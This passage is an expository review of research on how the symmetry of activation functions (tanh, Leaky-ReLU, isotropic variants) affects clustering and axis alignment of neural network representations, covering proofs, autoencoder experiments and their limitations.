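*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) connects compression to neural collapse by proving a bound that links a representation's superfluous information about the input to the variance within classes. As each class shrinks towards a point, the representation can hold less of this information. Neural collapse occurs in ReLU networks, so this kind of compression does not depend on saturation.

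### What the dispute left open

The dispute established that changing the activation function can make measured compression appear or disappear even when the task stays the same. The compression originally reported in tanh networks was a form of clustering, which can occur without random gradients or better generalisation. Whether ordinary ReLU layers compress is less clear, because the result depends on how the estimator treats the growth of their activations. No estimator is yet reliable for layers of hundreds of neurons, so the best evidence comes from very small networks or very narrow layers.

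Most of these experiments used classifiers, where clusters would be unsurprising with any activation function. They also compared only elementwise activation functions, which differ in saturation but share the same symmetry. A function that limited the length of the whole vector but kept its direction would saturate too, but it would not share that symmetry, and its outputs would fill a ball, which has no corners.

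## How the symmetry of an activation function could shape representations

Elementwise activation functions single out the neuron axes. Bird argues that training responds to this, so representations gather around directions that the function's symmetry makes special. Bird's position paper, *Isotropic Deep Learning* (2025), attributes such structure to human design choices. Part of this theory follows from symmetry alone, but the rest depends on how training unfolds over many steps.

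### Three kinds of symmetry

A function is equivariant under a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. Three kinds of equivariance matter for an activation function f that acts on a vector z:

1. Permutation equivariance: f(Pz) = P f(z) for every matrix P that reorders the entries of z.
2. Signed-permutation equivariance: f(Bz) = B f(z) for every matrix B that reorders the entries and may flip their signs.
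3. Rotation equivariance: f(Rz) = R f(z) for every orthogonal matrix R, which includes reflections as well as rotations.

Each kind implies the ones before it. With two neurons, there are 2 permutations, 8 signed permutations and infinitely many rotations.

Leaky-ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs turns (3, −1) into (3, −0.01), and swapping the two inputs swaps the two outputs. But flipping both input signs to (−3, 1) gives (−0.03, 1) instead of (−3, 0.01), so Leaky-ReLU is equivariant to permutations but not to sign flips.

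Tanh is also equivariant to signed permutations, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), but it is not equivariant to rotations. It maps (2, 0) to a vector of length 0.96, but if we first rotate (2, 0) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 1.41), the output is (0.89, 0.89), which has length 1.26.

Bird calls rotation-equivariant functions isotropic. The main example is isotropic tanh,

f(z) = tanh(‖z‖) z/‖z‖,

which keeps the direction of z and applies tanh to its length. It shortens both (2, 0) and its rotated version to 0.96.

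*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) notes that every isotropic function has the form f(z) = σ(‖z‖) z/‖z‖ for some function σ of the length. This is because the transformation that keeps z fixed and reverses every direction perpendicular to it must also keep f(z) fixed, so f(z) can have no part perpendicular to z. A rotation can turn z into any other vector of the same length, so σ can depend only on that length. The identity function, f(z) = z, fits this form, so a linear layer counts as isotropic.

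A function can keep the direction of every vector without being isotropic. One of Bird's variants of Leaky-ReLU multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends on its largest entry. It shortens (2, 0) and (√2, √2) by different amounts, although they have the same length. It is therefore sensitive to the neuron axes even though it does not act on each neuron separately.

Tanh and isotropic tanh give the same output for vectors along a neuron axis, but most vectors in a wide layer are far from any axis. If each of 18 neurons receives an input of 0.5, tanh shortens the vector by 8 per cent and isotropic tanh shortens it by 54 per cent. Replacing one with the other therefore changes the strength of the nonlinearity as well as its symmetry.

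### What the symmetry lets the weights do

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes to a layer the next layer can undo. They define the "intertwiner group" of an activation function f as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies f(Az) = B f(z) for all z. In a layer h = f(Wx + b), if we replace W with AW and b with Ab, and multiply the next layer's weights on the right by B⁻¹, the hidden vector changes from h to Bh but the network's outputs stay the same.

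With no activation function, A can be any invertible matrix. With the sigmoid, it can only be a permutation. ReLU and Leaky-ReLU also allow positive rescaling of each neuron. An isotropic function allows every rotation.

Godfrey and colleagues also proved that if every matrix in the ReLU group maps a finite set of rays to itself, all the rays must lie along neuron axes. For example, swapping two neurons leaves the ray through (1, 1) in place, but doubling the first neuron's activity moves it to the ray through (2, 1).

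This comes close to predicting axis-aligned rays, but trained representations need not have the symmetry of the activation function. The symmetry only guarantees that transforming a solution gives another network with the same outputs. If one neuron responds to cats and another to dogs, swapping them produces a different network that works equally well.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a five-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer, froze it and all earlier layers, and retrained the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random permutation with rescaling, as expected for ReLU. They also joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. When they allowed only permutations and rescalings at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent at most layers. Accuracy was higher with arbitrary linear maps,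 so networks trained from different starting weights differ by more than permutations and rescalings.

In another experiment, single neurons in a standard ResNet-50 were easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, but this was not the case in a version without the activation function at the end of each block. This suggests that the activation function contributes to axis alignment in a trained classifier, but the experiment did not measure clustering.

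In an isotropic network, the choice of neurons is largely arbitrary. We can write any weight matrix as W = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. Bird moves R and Q through the isotropic activation functions into the neighbouring layers. Each neuron in one layer then connects to at most one neuron in the next, and the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. We could use the same method to rotate a cluster onto a neuron axis after training without changing what the network computes.

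### One gradient step

To see how the activation function affects training, consider a layer with z = Wx + b and h = f(z). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and let J be the Jacobian of f, the matrix of the partial derivatives ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ. For both elementwise and isotropic functions J is symmetric, so the gradient with respect to z is Jg. The gradients with respect to W and b are then (Jg)xᵀ and Jg. If we take one gradient step of size η on this example alone and keep its input x fixed, the new value of z is

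z′ = (W − η(Jg)xᵀ)x + b − ηJg = z − η(‖x‖² + 1)Jg.

The factor ‖x‖² + 1 gives longer inputs larger steps. Bird suggests that reducing this imbalance may be part of why normalisation helps training, and *The Affine Divergence* (2026) develops this idea further. But the factor is the same for every activation function, so for a given x and g, only J can make the steps differ from one activation function to another.

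For an elementwise function φ, J is a diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(zᵢ), so it multiplies each component of g by the slope at the corresponding neuron.

For an isotropic function, let r = ‖z‖ and let ẑ = z/r be the unit vector along z. Then

J = (σ(r)/r) I + (σ′(r) − σ(r)/r) ẑẑᵀ.

If z moves a small distance outwards, the output's length changes by σ′(r) times that distance. If z moves the same distance sideways, its direction changes, and the output moves sideways by σ(r)/r times that distance. So J multiplies the component of g parallel to z by σ′(r) and the perpendicular component by σ(r)/r.

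For example, let z = (1.5, 0.2) and let the gradient be g = (1, 1). The slopes of tanh are 0.18 at 1.5 and 0.96 at 0.2, so Jg is about (0.18, 0.96). This turns the gradient by about 34 degrees, towards the second neuron's axis. Isotropic tanh multiplies the part of g along z by 0.18 and the part perpendicular to z by 0.60. The result is about (0.13, 0.54), which is turned about 32 degrees from g.

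Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives z = (0.92, 1.20) and g = (0, 1.41). The gradient now lies along the second neuron's axis, so tanh shortens it to (0, 0.43) without turning it. Isotropic tanh gives (−0.29, 0.47), which is its previous result rotated by 45 degrees, so it still turns the gradient by about 32 degrees.

The two functions therefore don't differ consistently in how much they bend the gradient. If we follow the step in the original example through to h, which multiplies by J once more, it turns by 43 degrees with tanh and 46 with isotropic tanh. But with tanh the bending depends on how z and g lie relative to the neuron axes, whereas with isotropic tanh it depends only on the length of z and the angle between g and z.

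### From bent steps to clusters

Bird explains clustering by noting that an elementwise activation function behaves differently in different regions. Some of these regions may be more useful to the network than others, so training may move representations into them. If all the representations moved into one region, the network would lose distinctions between inputs. But the function's symmetry provides several copies of each region, so the representations can spread over these copies and stay distinguishable.

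An orthant is a region in which each neuron's sign is fixed, like a quadrant in the plane. Tanh behaves the same way in every orthant, apart from the signs. Leaky-ReLU behaves the same way only in orthants with the same number of negative entries, so a layer of 18 neurons has 19 kinds of orthant. The all-positive and all-negative orthants are each the only one of their kind. An isotropic function behaves the same way in every direction, so no direction is more useful than another, although some lengths may be.

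Bird offers a more specific explanation for the diagonal beams in autoencoders with Leaky-ReLU. The function leaves a vector unchanged only in the all-positive orthant, which few representations may occupy before training. Training may therefore stretch the representations along the diagonal through this orthant, so that more of them cross its boundary. Bird acknowledges that this does not explain the structure in tanh networks.

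Bird uses the gradient calculation to propose a mechanism. Elementwise functions change the direction of gradients differently in different orthants, and Bird suggests that over many steps this may create attractors, which are places that representations move towards and stay in. The calculation covers only one step, so it does not establish this conjecture.

With tanh, isotropic tanh or Leaky-ReLU, Jg is zero only when g is zero, and otherwise has a positive component along g. If we trained on one example with its input to the layer fixed, its representation could stop moving only where the gradient of the loss with respect to it was zero. The activation function could change the representation's path or slow it down, but could not add new stopping points. Regions where the representation moves slowly could still matter in a training run of limited length, as saturation does in tanh networks.

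With many examples, the representations also affect each other, because they share the same weights. For a batch of N examples, one step changes the representation of example i by

Δzᵢ = −(η/N) Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ + 1) Jⱼgⱼ.

Each representation therefore responds to the gradients of all the examples, with weights that depend on how similar their inputs are. Two representations approach each other only if their changes differ in a direction that reduces the gap between them, and they merge only if this continues over many steps. Whether this happens depends on the data, the loss and the other layers as well as J.

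A proof would have to follow these changes throughout training and show that nearby representations keep getting closer. Yang and colleagues did something similar for a network with one hidden layer, but only for a particular activation function and inputs that were already clustered. Bird's calculation covers one step in one layer, and Bird notes that higher-order effects may not be negligible.

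### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts that networks with elementwise activation functions will develop dense regions arranged according to the function's symmetry. The arrangement should recur across starting weights, datasets and tasks, and it should change when the symmetry changes, for example when Leaky-ReLU replaces tanh. Isotropic networks should lack such an arrangement.

The symmetry does not determine how many dense regions form, where they lie or how sharp they are. They could lie on the axes, on diagonals or in between, and Bird allows for a single dense region. The theory would fit both a slightly uneven distribution and a set of narrow beams, so it would be difficult to refute by studying elementwise networks alone.

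Tanh is equivariant to signed permutations and the sigmoid is not, even though the two functions are closely related. The sigmoid of t equals 1/2 + tanh(t/2)/2, so we can turn any sigmoid network into a tanh network with the same outputs by adjusting its weights and biases. If the symmetry group determines how representations are arranged, the two functions should produce different arrangements. Comparing them would show whether the sign flips matter or only the fact that both functions act on each neuron separately.

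The symmetry group also doesn't determine how strong the effect is. Leaky-ReLU has the same symmetry with a slope of 0.999 as with a slope of 0.01, but at 0.999 it is almost linear. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) therefore measures how far a function departs from rotation equivariance. Its "equivariance error" is the average of ‖f(Rz) − R f(z)‖² over random rotations R and the values of z in the trained network, divided by the average of ‖f(z)‖².

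They trained 16-layer networks with shortcuts on MNIST and compared the weights of neighbouring layers. For each layer, they found the input direction that the weights amplify most, then measured how closely it matched the next layer's direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Activation function | Equivariance error | Match between layers | Test accuracy |
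|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.26 | 91% |
| Isotropic, rescales every vector to length 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 96% |
| Leaky-ReLU, slope 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 93% |
| Leaky-ReLU, slope 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 97% |
| Leaky-ReLU, slope 0.1 | 8.8 | 0.91 | 97% |
| ReLU | 193 | 0.96 | 98% |

The three versions of Leaky-ReLU belong to the same intertwiner group, but the match between layers ranges from 0.27 to 0.91. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the group is too coarse to predict the effect. Accuracy does not explain the difference between slopes of 0.5 and 0.1, because those networks performed equally well. The results support Bird's broader claim that breaking rotation symmetry affects what a network learns. However, they concern the alignment of weights between layers, and representations could be clustered or spread out whether that alignment is strong or weak.

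The study's isotropic comparison failed in an earlier version because the function it used, z tanh(‖z‖), was nearly the identity. The vectors in the network were so long that tanh(‖z‖) was almost exactly 1, so the comparison did not test an isotropic nonlinearity. Isotropic tanh has the same problem with short vectors, for which it is almost linear.

### What rotation symmetry proves

One part of Bird's prediction can be proved without a theory of attractors. Under certain conditions, isotropic networks cannot have a systematic tendency to align with their neuron axes. The proof below adapts a method from *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020), but does not appear in that paper or in Bird's work. Li, Zhang and Arora showed that if a fully connected network starts with Gaussian weights and is trained by plain or momentum gradient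 descent, rotating all the inputs does not change its predictions on average over starting weights. The same reasoning applies to a hidden layer with an isotropic activation function.

Let W and b be the layer's weights and biases, and let V be the next layer's weights. For any orthogonal matrix R, replace W with RW, b with Rb and V with VRᵀ, and leave everything else unchanged.

1. The network's outputs stay the same, because VRᵀf(RWx + Rb) = VRᵀR f(Wx + b) = V f(Wx + b). The loss therefore stays the same too.
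2. The gradients change in the same way as the weights, because the replacement preserves both the loss and distances between sets of weights. A gradient step from the rotated weights therefore leads to the rotated version of the original result. Repeating this shows that the whole training run rotates, if both runs use the same batches. Momentum and ordinary weight decay don't affect the argument.
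3. Suppose that the starting weights are exactly as likely as their rotated version. This is true if the entries of W and V are independent Gaussians with mean zero and one variance per matrix, and the biases start at zero. The trained weights are then also as likely as their rotated version.
4. The rotated weights give every input the hidden vector Rh instead of h. Over random starting weights, the whole arrangement of representations is therefore as likely as any rotation of it.

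A cluster is then no more likely to lie near a neuron axis than near any other direction. With 18 neurons, a random direction has only about a 1 in 34,000 chance of lying within 30 degrees of an axis. If alignment appeared repeatedly in such networks, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

Some common choices violate these assumptions. Jeong and colleagues used PyTorch's default starting weights, which come from a uniform rather than a Gaussian distribution. The optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so it preserves symmetry only under permutations and sign flips, as Li and colleagues point out. The same rotation must apply to all the layers that shortcuts connect, so these layers must all have isotropic activation functions.

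In a plain network, one-hot labels can influence whether a hidden layer forms clusters, but they cannot make the clusters favour its neuron axes if that layer's activation function is rotationally symmetric. The other layers don't need symmetric activation functions, and the labels can take any form, because the next layer's weights can compensate for any rotation of the layer's output.

The proof does not rule out clusters in a single network. Every training run could produce two tight clusters, as long as their directions varied randomly between runs. Linear networks, which count as isotropic, can form clusters, such as the collapsed words in Laurent and colleagues' experiment.

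Symmetry also doesn't prove that elementwise functions must produce clusters. If we replace the rotations in the proof with permutations, it shows only that no neuron is special on average over training runs. Representations could meet this condition by forming beams along every neuron axis or an evenly spread cloud. For example, Goldfeld and colleagues' tanh network formed no tight clusters when they stopped its weights from growing, even though its activation function's symmetry was unchanged.

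## Autoencoder experiments that change only the activation function

Bird tested the symmetry theory by training autoencoders that differed only in their activation functions. An earlier study had rotated the directions that the activation function makes special, to see whether representations would rotate with them, while the later study removed those directions.

### Rotating the special directions

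Ordinary tanh acts along the neuron axes. If representations align with those axes, the cause could be tanh or something else about individual neurons. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated these possibilities with a version of tanh that acts along any chosen unit vectors b₁, …, b_m:

f(z) = Σ tanh(max(0, z·bᵢ)) bᵢ.

In a layer of n neurons, choosing n perpendicular directions and their opposites gives ordinary tanh in a rotated frame. Other choices give functions with fewer or more special directions. Bird added a correction to these functions so that they still equal tanh along each special direction.

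Bird trained autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR, then swept a cone through every plane that contains two special directions and counted the representations inside the cone at each angle. In the main example, the cone includes representations within 26 degrees of its centre. Peaks in the count at the special directions indicate alignment, and peaks midway between them indicate what Bird calls anti-alignment.

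In an MNIST autoencoder with 24 latent neurons, peaks appeared at the special directions after training but not before. In a network with 10 latent neurons, sweeps based on the neuron axes or on random directions gave almost no signal. The representations therefore aligned with the activation function's axes rather than the neuron axes.

This control is not a second demonstration of alignment, because a rotated tanh is equivalent to an ordinary tanh with rotated weights on either side. Bird used Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent with momentum, so the rotation proof in the previous section applies. If representations align with the axes of an ordinary tanh, they must on average align equally well with those of a rotated one. The control does confirm that nothing else in the set-up singled out the neurons.

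The 24-neuron result also suggests one dense group of representations instead of several. The peak share of images inside the cone was about 90 per cent in some planes and almost zero in many others. Two cones of this width around perpendicular directions do not overlap, so only one special direction can have 90 per cent of the images in its cone, and most of the representations must have pointed roughly the same way.

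With n + 1 evenly spaced special directions, representations gathered between the directions in small autoencoders and along them in larger ones, so the special directions do not determine where the dense regions form. In a larger CIFAR network, Bird also found individual directions that seemed meaningful. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. These examples are hand-picked and their labels are subjective, and some other directions showed no such difference between classes.

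Every network in this study had some special directions, so it could not show whether the dense regions would disappear without them.

### Removing the special directions

The later experiment compared ordinary tanh with isotropic tanh, which keeps every vector's direction. In Bird's autoencoders, the encoder is a single affine map from the image to n neurons. Zero to three hidden blocks follow, each consisting of the activation function and an affine map from n neurons to n neurons. The decoder applies the activation function, then an affine map back to the image's size. Most networks had 18, 24 or 32 neurons per latent layer.

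The training settings were the same for both functions. Bird minimised the mean squared error on CIFAR or MNIST images for 125 passes through the data, with batches of 24, a learning rate of 0.08 and a momentum of 0.9. The initial weights came from a Gaussian distribution, and the initial biases were zero. Each condition had five networks, none with a classification layer.

Bird measured each latent layer after its affine map and before the next activation function. The first latent layer comes before any activation function, so the flat ends of tanh cannot squeeze its representations directly. Tanh can affect them only through the gradients that train the encoder.

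However, Bird measured the vectors before the activation function, and the decoder receives them after it. Suppose one neuron has a value of 10 and the other 17 have values of 0.5. This vector is only 12 degrees from the first neuron's axis, but tanh increases the angle to 62 degrees. Vectors that are close to an axis before tanh can therefore be far from it afterwards. Isotropic tanh would leave the angle at 12 degrees.

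The set-up also meets the conditions of the rotation proof, so the isotropic networks could not systematically favour the neuron axes. The experiment could still show whether the tanh networks favoured those axes, and whether the isotropic networks formed clusters in other directions.

### What the plots leave out

To display the representations of an 18-neuron layer in two dimensions, Bird projected them onto each of the 153 planes spanned by pairs of neuron axes. A vector appears in a plane only if its projection is more than 0.75 times the vector's length, which means the vector lies within about 41 degrees of the plane. All the planes are then overlaid in one picture, where brightness shows density. Unlike the spotlight, this method keeps the lengths of the vectors.

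This procedure gives some vectors much more weight than others. A vector along one neuron's axis appears in 17 planes, and a vector midway between two axes appears in only one. A vector spread equally over four or more neurons appears in none.

Bird identified two artefacts. The first comes from repeatedly counting vectors near an axis, which amplifies chance variations in density there. When Bird plotted 60,000 random vectors with no preferred direction, some plots still had faint clusters along the axes. The second arises because raw pixel values all lie between 0 and 1, so the images lie in the same general direction from the origin. Even an untrained encoder can then produce a dense patch, often midway between two axes. Standardising each pixel, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, largely removed this patch in simulated data. The main results use raw images,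 and the additional results mostly use standardised ones. Tanh networks formed beams with both, but the beams were more diffuse with standardised images.

Bird set the brightness scale separately for each network, using all stages of its training, so that the plots would show that network's development. Dense beams late in training can therefore make earlier plots of the same network look black, and equal brightness in two networks does not mean equal density.

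The threshold also excludes most directions from the plot. A random direction in n dimensions appears in a given plane with probability (1 − 0.75²)^((n − 2)/2). With 18 neurons this is about 0.0013, so the chance that the direction appears in any of the 153 planes is at most 21 per cent. This bound falls to 3 per cent with 24 neurons and 0.2 per cent with 32. If an isotropic network formed a tight cluster in a random direction, the plot would probably not show it.

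This makes sparse plots hard to interpret. The plots of isotropic networks became emptier as the layers widened, which Bird interprets as representations spreading evenly over a larger space. But in a test with three hidden blocks, the plots of three of the five tanh networks were also nearly empty at the first latent layer, and Bird suspects that these networks formed tight clusters outside the visible region. Either interpretation could be right, but an empty plot is consistent with both.

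### Beams and round clouds

With raw CIFAR images, 18 neurons and no hidden blocks, all five tanh networks developed narrow beams, which started out diffuse and sharpened during training. Most lay along the neuron axes or the diagonals between them, and some lay at other angles. The five isotropic networks kept roughly round clouds. In a deeper version with three latent layers, the beams of four tanh networks drifted during training and settled on the axes.

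Wider tanh networks had denser beams along the axes. But with only 12 neurons, some tanh networks had fewer visible representations than isotropic ones, which Bird interprets as avoidance of the axes. The effect was also weaker on MNIST. Many representations in the first latent layer of the tanh networks stayed near the origin, and Bird had to brighten the picture to show the structure along the axes. This structure was clearer in the next layer.

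Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU, which does not saturate. The isotropic version multiplies vectors shorter than 1 by 0.01 and subtracts 0.99 from the length of longer ones. There were also two versions with the same symmetry as tanh, under reordering and sign flips. One acts on each neuron separately, with a slope of 0.01 near zero and a slope of 1 further out on both sides. The other, the max-norm version, depends on M, the largest absolute entry of the vector z:

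f(z) = αz if M < ε, and f(z) = (1 − (1 − α)ε/M) z otherwise,

where α is 0.01 and ε is a threshold. The table shows the typical results for 18 neurons at the first latent layer on CIFAR.

| Activation function | Keeps direction | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | No | Narrow beams, mostly along axes or diagonals |
| Leaky-ReLU | No | Two opposite beams along one diagonal |
| Sign-symmetric Leaky-ReLU, elementwise | No | Beams along axes, some about 25 degrees away; fainter with standardised images |
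| Sign-symmetric Leaky-ReLU, max-norm | Yes | Beams along axes |
| Isotropic tanh | Yes | Round clouds, with off-axis clusters in some deeper networks |
| Isotropic Leaky-ReLU | Yes | Smoother clouds, with some clumps |

Making Leaky-ReLU symmetric under sign flips moved the beams from a diagonal to the axes, where they often lie in tanh networks. This supports Bird's claim that a function's symmetry influences how representations are arranged, although the new versions also differ from Leaky-ReLU in shape. Bird also tried a version with an intermediate symmetry, under reordering and even numbers of sign flips, but it failed to train.

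Bird links the diagonal beams of ordinary Leaky-ReLU to the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which runs through the region where every neuron is positive. But a vector in exactly that direction has equal activity in all 18 neurons, so its projection onto the plane of any two neurons is a third of its length, and the threshold excludes it. In every vector in a visible beam, two neurons account for more than 56 per cent of the squared length. The plots may therefore show the edge of a larger group around the full diagonal, as Bird suggests for some other networks, but they do not show the group itself.

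### Is keeping the direction enough?

Isotropic functions never change a vector's direction, whereas elementwise functions usually do. The round clouds might therefore appear because isotropic functions are a weaker kind of nonlinearity, not because of their symmetry.

The max-norm version of Leaky-ReLU tests this explanation, because it also keeps the direction of every vector. It still produced beams along the neuron axes, including in networks with the same width, depth and standardised images as the isotropic Leaky-ReLU networks. So keeping the direction is not enough to prevent beams, and a function can produce them without acting on each neuron separately.

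The two functions still scale vectors by different amounts away from the axes. Suppose both have a threshold of 1 and receive a vector with 18 entries of 0.5. Its length is 2.12, so isotropic Leaky-ReLU multiplies it by 0.53, but its largest entry is below 1, so the max-norm version multiplies it by 0.01. Researchers could connect the two functions by measuring a vector's size as (Σ|zᵢ|^p)^(1/p). This equals the ordinary length when p is 2 and approaches the largest entry as p grows. If rotation symmetry is what matters, beams should emerge as p moves away from 2.

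### Clusters or a stretched cloud

Bird reports about 200,000 hits in the plots of trained tanh networks, compared with about 2,000 in the plots of isotropic networks and of tanh networks early in training. Bird takes this as a sign that the great majority of representations lie along the beams. But a single vector can count 17 times, so 200,000 hits could come from as few as about 12,000 vectors, a fifth of the 60,000 images that Bird gives as the sample size.

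The lower count of 2,000 is also surprising, because 60,000 vectors spread evenly in all directions would produce about 12,000 hits. It suggests that many representations in the isotropic networks pointed in directions that the planes miss, possibly because raw images share a direction.

Even a real increase in alignment can occur without separate clusters. If the representations formed one smooth Gaussian cloud, 3.3 times as long in the direction of one neuron as in every other direction, 60,000 vectors and 18 neurons would produce about 200,000 hits. The cloud would look like two opposite beams with a dark gap between them, because the threshold removes vectors near the origin, where the other 17 neurons make up most of a vector's length.

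Overlaying the planes can make the same cloud look like a cross. If the cloud is longest along the ninth neuron's axis, that axis is horizontal in nine planes and vertical in eight, so one continuous cloud looks like four separate beams. A cloud stretched along a combination of several neurons can similarly produce beams at several angles.

The plots are therefore better evidence for axis alignment than for quantisation. Bird thinks the beams are unlikely to connect outside the visible region, because so few representations remain there. But this argument relies on counting hits as separate vectors, and a stretched cloud would connect through the centre. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance before plotting would help to settle the question, because it would make a cloud stretched along one axis round but leave separate rays along several axes separate.

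All this evidence is visual. Bird gives no numerical measure of clustering, and explains that the theory does not yet predict where the clusters should lie, which makes a suitable test hard to design. A simpler check would be to ask someone to sort ten unlabelled plots into five from tanh networks and five from isotropic ones. The chance of getting all ten right by guessing is 1 in 252. This check would test whether the plots differ reliably, but not whether they differ in clustering.

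### Off-axis clusters in isotropic networks

Some isotropic networks did form visible clusters. With three latent layers, three of the five networks had clear clusters away from the neuron axes, and the other two had fainter ones. Bird attributes the clusters to the task, because an isotropic function favours no direction. In later latent layers of the same networks, the clouds were largely smooth again.

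An isotropic function could still contribute to these clusters, because the rotation proof covers only the directions they point in. Bird also kept the task the same when changing the depth, and the network with a single latent layer had much smoother clouds. So these experiments show that the visible clusters depended on depth, but not what a different task would have done. The data is another possible cause, because the main results use raw images.

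Researchers could test the task explanation by training the same isotropic network on the same images with different targets, such as the full picture or only its outline. If the clusters then grouped the images differently, the task would be a more plausible cause. If the groups stayed the same, they would more likely come from the data or the architecture.

### Reconstruction error

Bird found that isotropic networks usually reconstructed unseen images more accurately than ordinary ones. With standardised CIFAR images, isotropic tanh had a lower error than ordinary tanh at every width and depth. Isotropic Leaky-ReLU beat ordinary Leaky-ReLU by a large margin at every depth tested.

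There were exceptions. On raw CIFAR images, the two kinds of tanh often performed about equally well. After Bird converted the errors to a common scale, ordinary tanh trained on raw images had the lowest error of the four combinations of function and image preparation in networks with 32 neurons and two hidden blocks. On MNIST, ordinary tanh was slightly better with 32 neurons and three hidden blocks. Bird calls the performance results preliminary.

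Quantisation could explain the higher errors, because merging directions discards information. But changing the activation function changes both the clustering and the error, so the comparison cannot show that one causes the other.

Other comparisons among the tanh networks do not fit that explanation well. Wider networks had denser beams but usually lower errors. Raw images produced slightly sharper beams than standardised ones, yet Bird notes that ordinary tanh tended to have lower errors on raw images. Sharper beams therefore do not always accompany worse reconstruction, but beams may still be harmful, because width and image preparation also affect the error in other ways.

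The architecture may provide a simpler explanation. The decoder ends with an affine map from n neurons, so all the reconstructions lie in a flat n-dimensional subspace, however many hidden blocks come before that map. Principal component analysis finds the subspace of that dimension with the smallest squared error on the training images, and a network without activation functions can match it. No activation function can therefore achieve a lower error on those images than the best linear network.

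In this task, then, an activation function can at best avoid interfering with the linear solution. Isotropic functions may have had lower errors because they interfered less under these training settings. This would also fit the finding that errors often rose with depth, since every hidden block adds another activation function. Bird used the same learning rate for all the networks, which may have suited the isotropic functions better.

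The same reasoning supports Bird's main claim that the task does not require the beams. The linear solution represents continuous variation in the images continuously, without separating it into beams. The task also does not rule out a latent cloud stretched along one neuron, because the linear solution's decoder can shrink that direction again without losing accuracy.

It also raises a problem for Bird's explanation of the Leaky-ReLU beams, which assumes that the network benefits from the function's nonlinearity, when a nonlinearity doesn't help on this task. Training might instead push representations into the all-positive region because Leaky-ReLU leaves them unchanged there. But that would more naturally produce one beam than the two opposite beams in the plots, so neither explanation is complete.

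### Superposition

A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. According to Bird, *Toy Models of Superposition* explains the geometry of these directions as a balance between storing more features and limiting interference between them. This balance depends on how rarely each feature occurs. The directions may be perpendicular, arranged in opposite pairs, or spread more evenly in larger groups.

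Bird argues that the symmetry of the activation function is more likely than the task to determine the geometry. On the same reconstruction task, tanh networks tended to form perpendicular beams, while ordinary Leaky-ReLU networks directly formed an opposite pair. If the task alone determined the geometry, the two functions should have produced similar arrangements.

But the two studies measure different things. *Toy Models of Superposition* often examined the directions stored in a network's weights, as Bird notes, whereas the autoencoder study measured the representations of whole images. Suppose two neurons store five features in directions 72 degrees apart. The representations form five rays if each input contains only one feature, at varying strength, but can fill the plane if inputs contain several features at once, because the features' directions are added together. The directions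 themselves are the same in both cases. Smooth representations are therefore compatible with superposition in the weights, as Bird also acknowledges.

The opposite pair may also be the two ends of one stretched cloud rather than two features. Photographs have no known list of features, so Bird could not vary how often each one occurred. The results suggest that the activation function affects the geometry, but they do not show that it matters more than the frequency of features. A direct comparison would use artificial data with known features and vary their frequency and the activation function separately.

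### Follow-up by the same author

Bird's 2026 paper on isotropic activation functions tests a premise of the ablation, that the neuron axes play no role in an isotropic network. Bird trained 20 networks for each of seven variants to classify the Caltech-256 photographs, using two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Rotating the hidden layers to simplify their connections, as described in the previous section, changed the outputs by less than 0.001 per cent.

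These tests concern outputs and weights, so they do not show whether the representations form clusters. The 2026 paper also avoids comparing the performance of isotropic and elementwise functions, because isotropic tanh is an unoptimised placeholder. The same caution applies to comparing their reconstruction errors.

The same author wrote the spotlight study, the ablation and the 2026 paper, so their agreement is not independent replication. Jeong and colleagues independently compared activation functions but did not examine the shape of the representations.

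## How task and activation function act together

Bird varied the activation function in autoencoders trained on the same task, while most experiments on neural collapse used ReLU throughout and varied the data. Neither design shows whether the effect of an activation function depends on the task. Three groups of researchers have varied both the task and the activation function, and all found that the effect does depend on the task, but they disagree about which functions make representations follow the labels.

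### Comparing a representation with inputs and labels

In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained small classifiers with tanh or ReLU activations to find out whether the geometry of the hidden layer resembles that of the raw inputs or that of the labels. They measured this mainly by kernel alignment.

To calculate a kernel, we subtract the average representation from every representation and take the dot product of each pair. This gives a table K with one row and one column per input. The alignment of two kernels is

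C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂)).

Tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, so C is 1 when the tables are proportional. "Input alignment" compares the hidden layer's kernel with that of the inputs, and "target alignment" compares it with that of the labels.

If four inputs are equally far apart and have the labels +1, +1, −1 and −1, the alignment between inputs and labels is 0.58. A hidden layer that preserves the arrangement of the inputs has an input alignment of 1 and a target alignment of 0.58. If the layer merges each class into a single point, its input alignment is 0.58 and its target alignment is 1.

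A target alignment of 1 means that each class has collapsed to a point, but a fairly high value does not imply a gap between classes. For example, the evenly spaced numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a target alignment of 0.77 when the lower and upper halves have different labels. Rotating a representation leaves its kernel unchanged, so target alignment does not depend on how the representation is oriented relative to the neuron axes.

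### Four clusters and two labels

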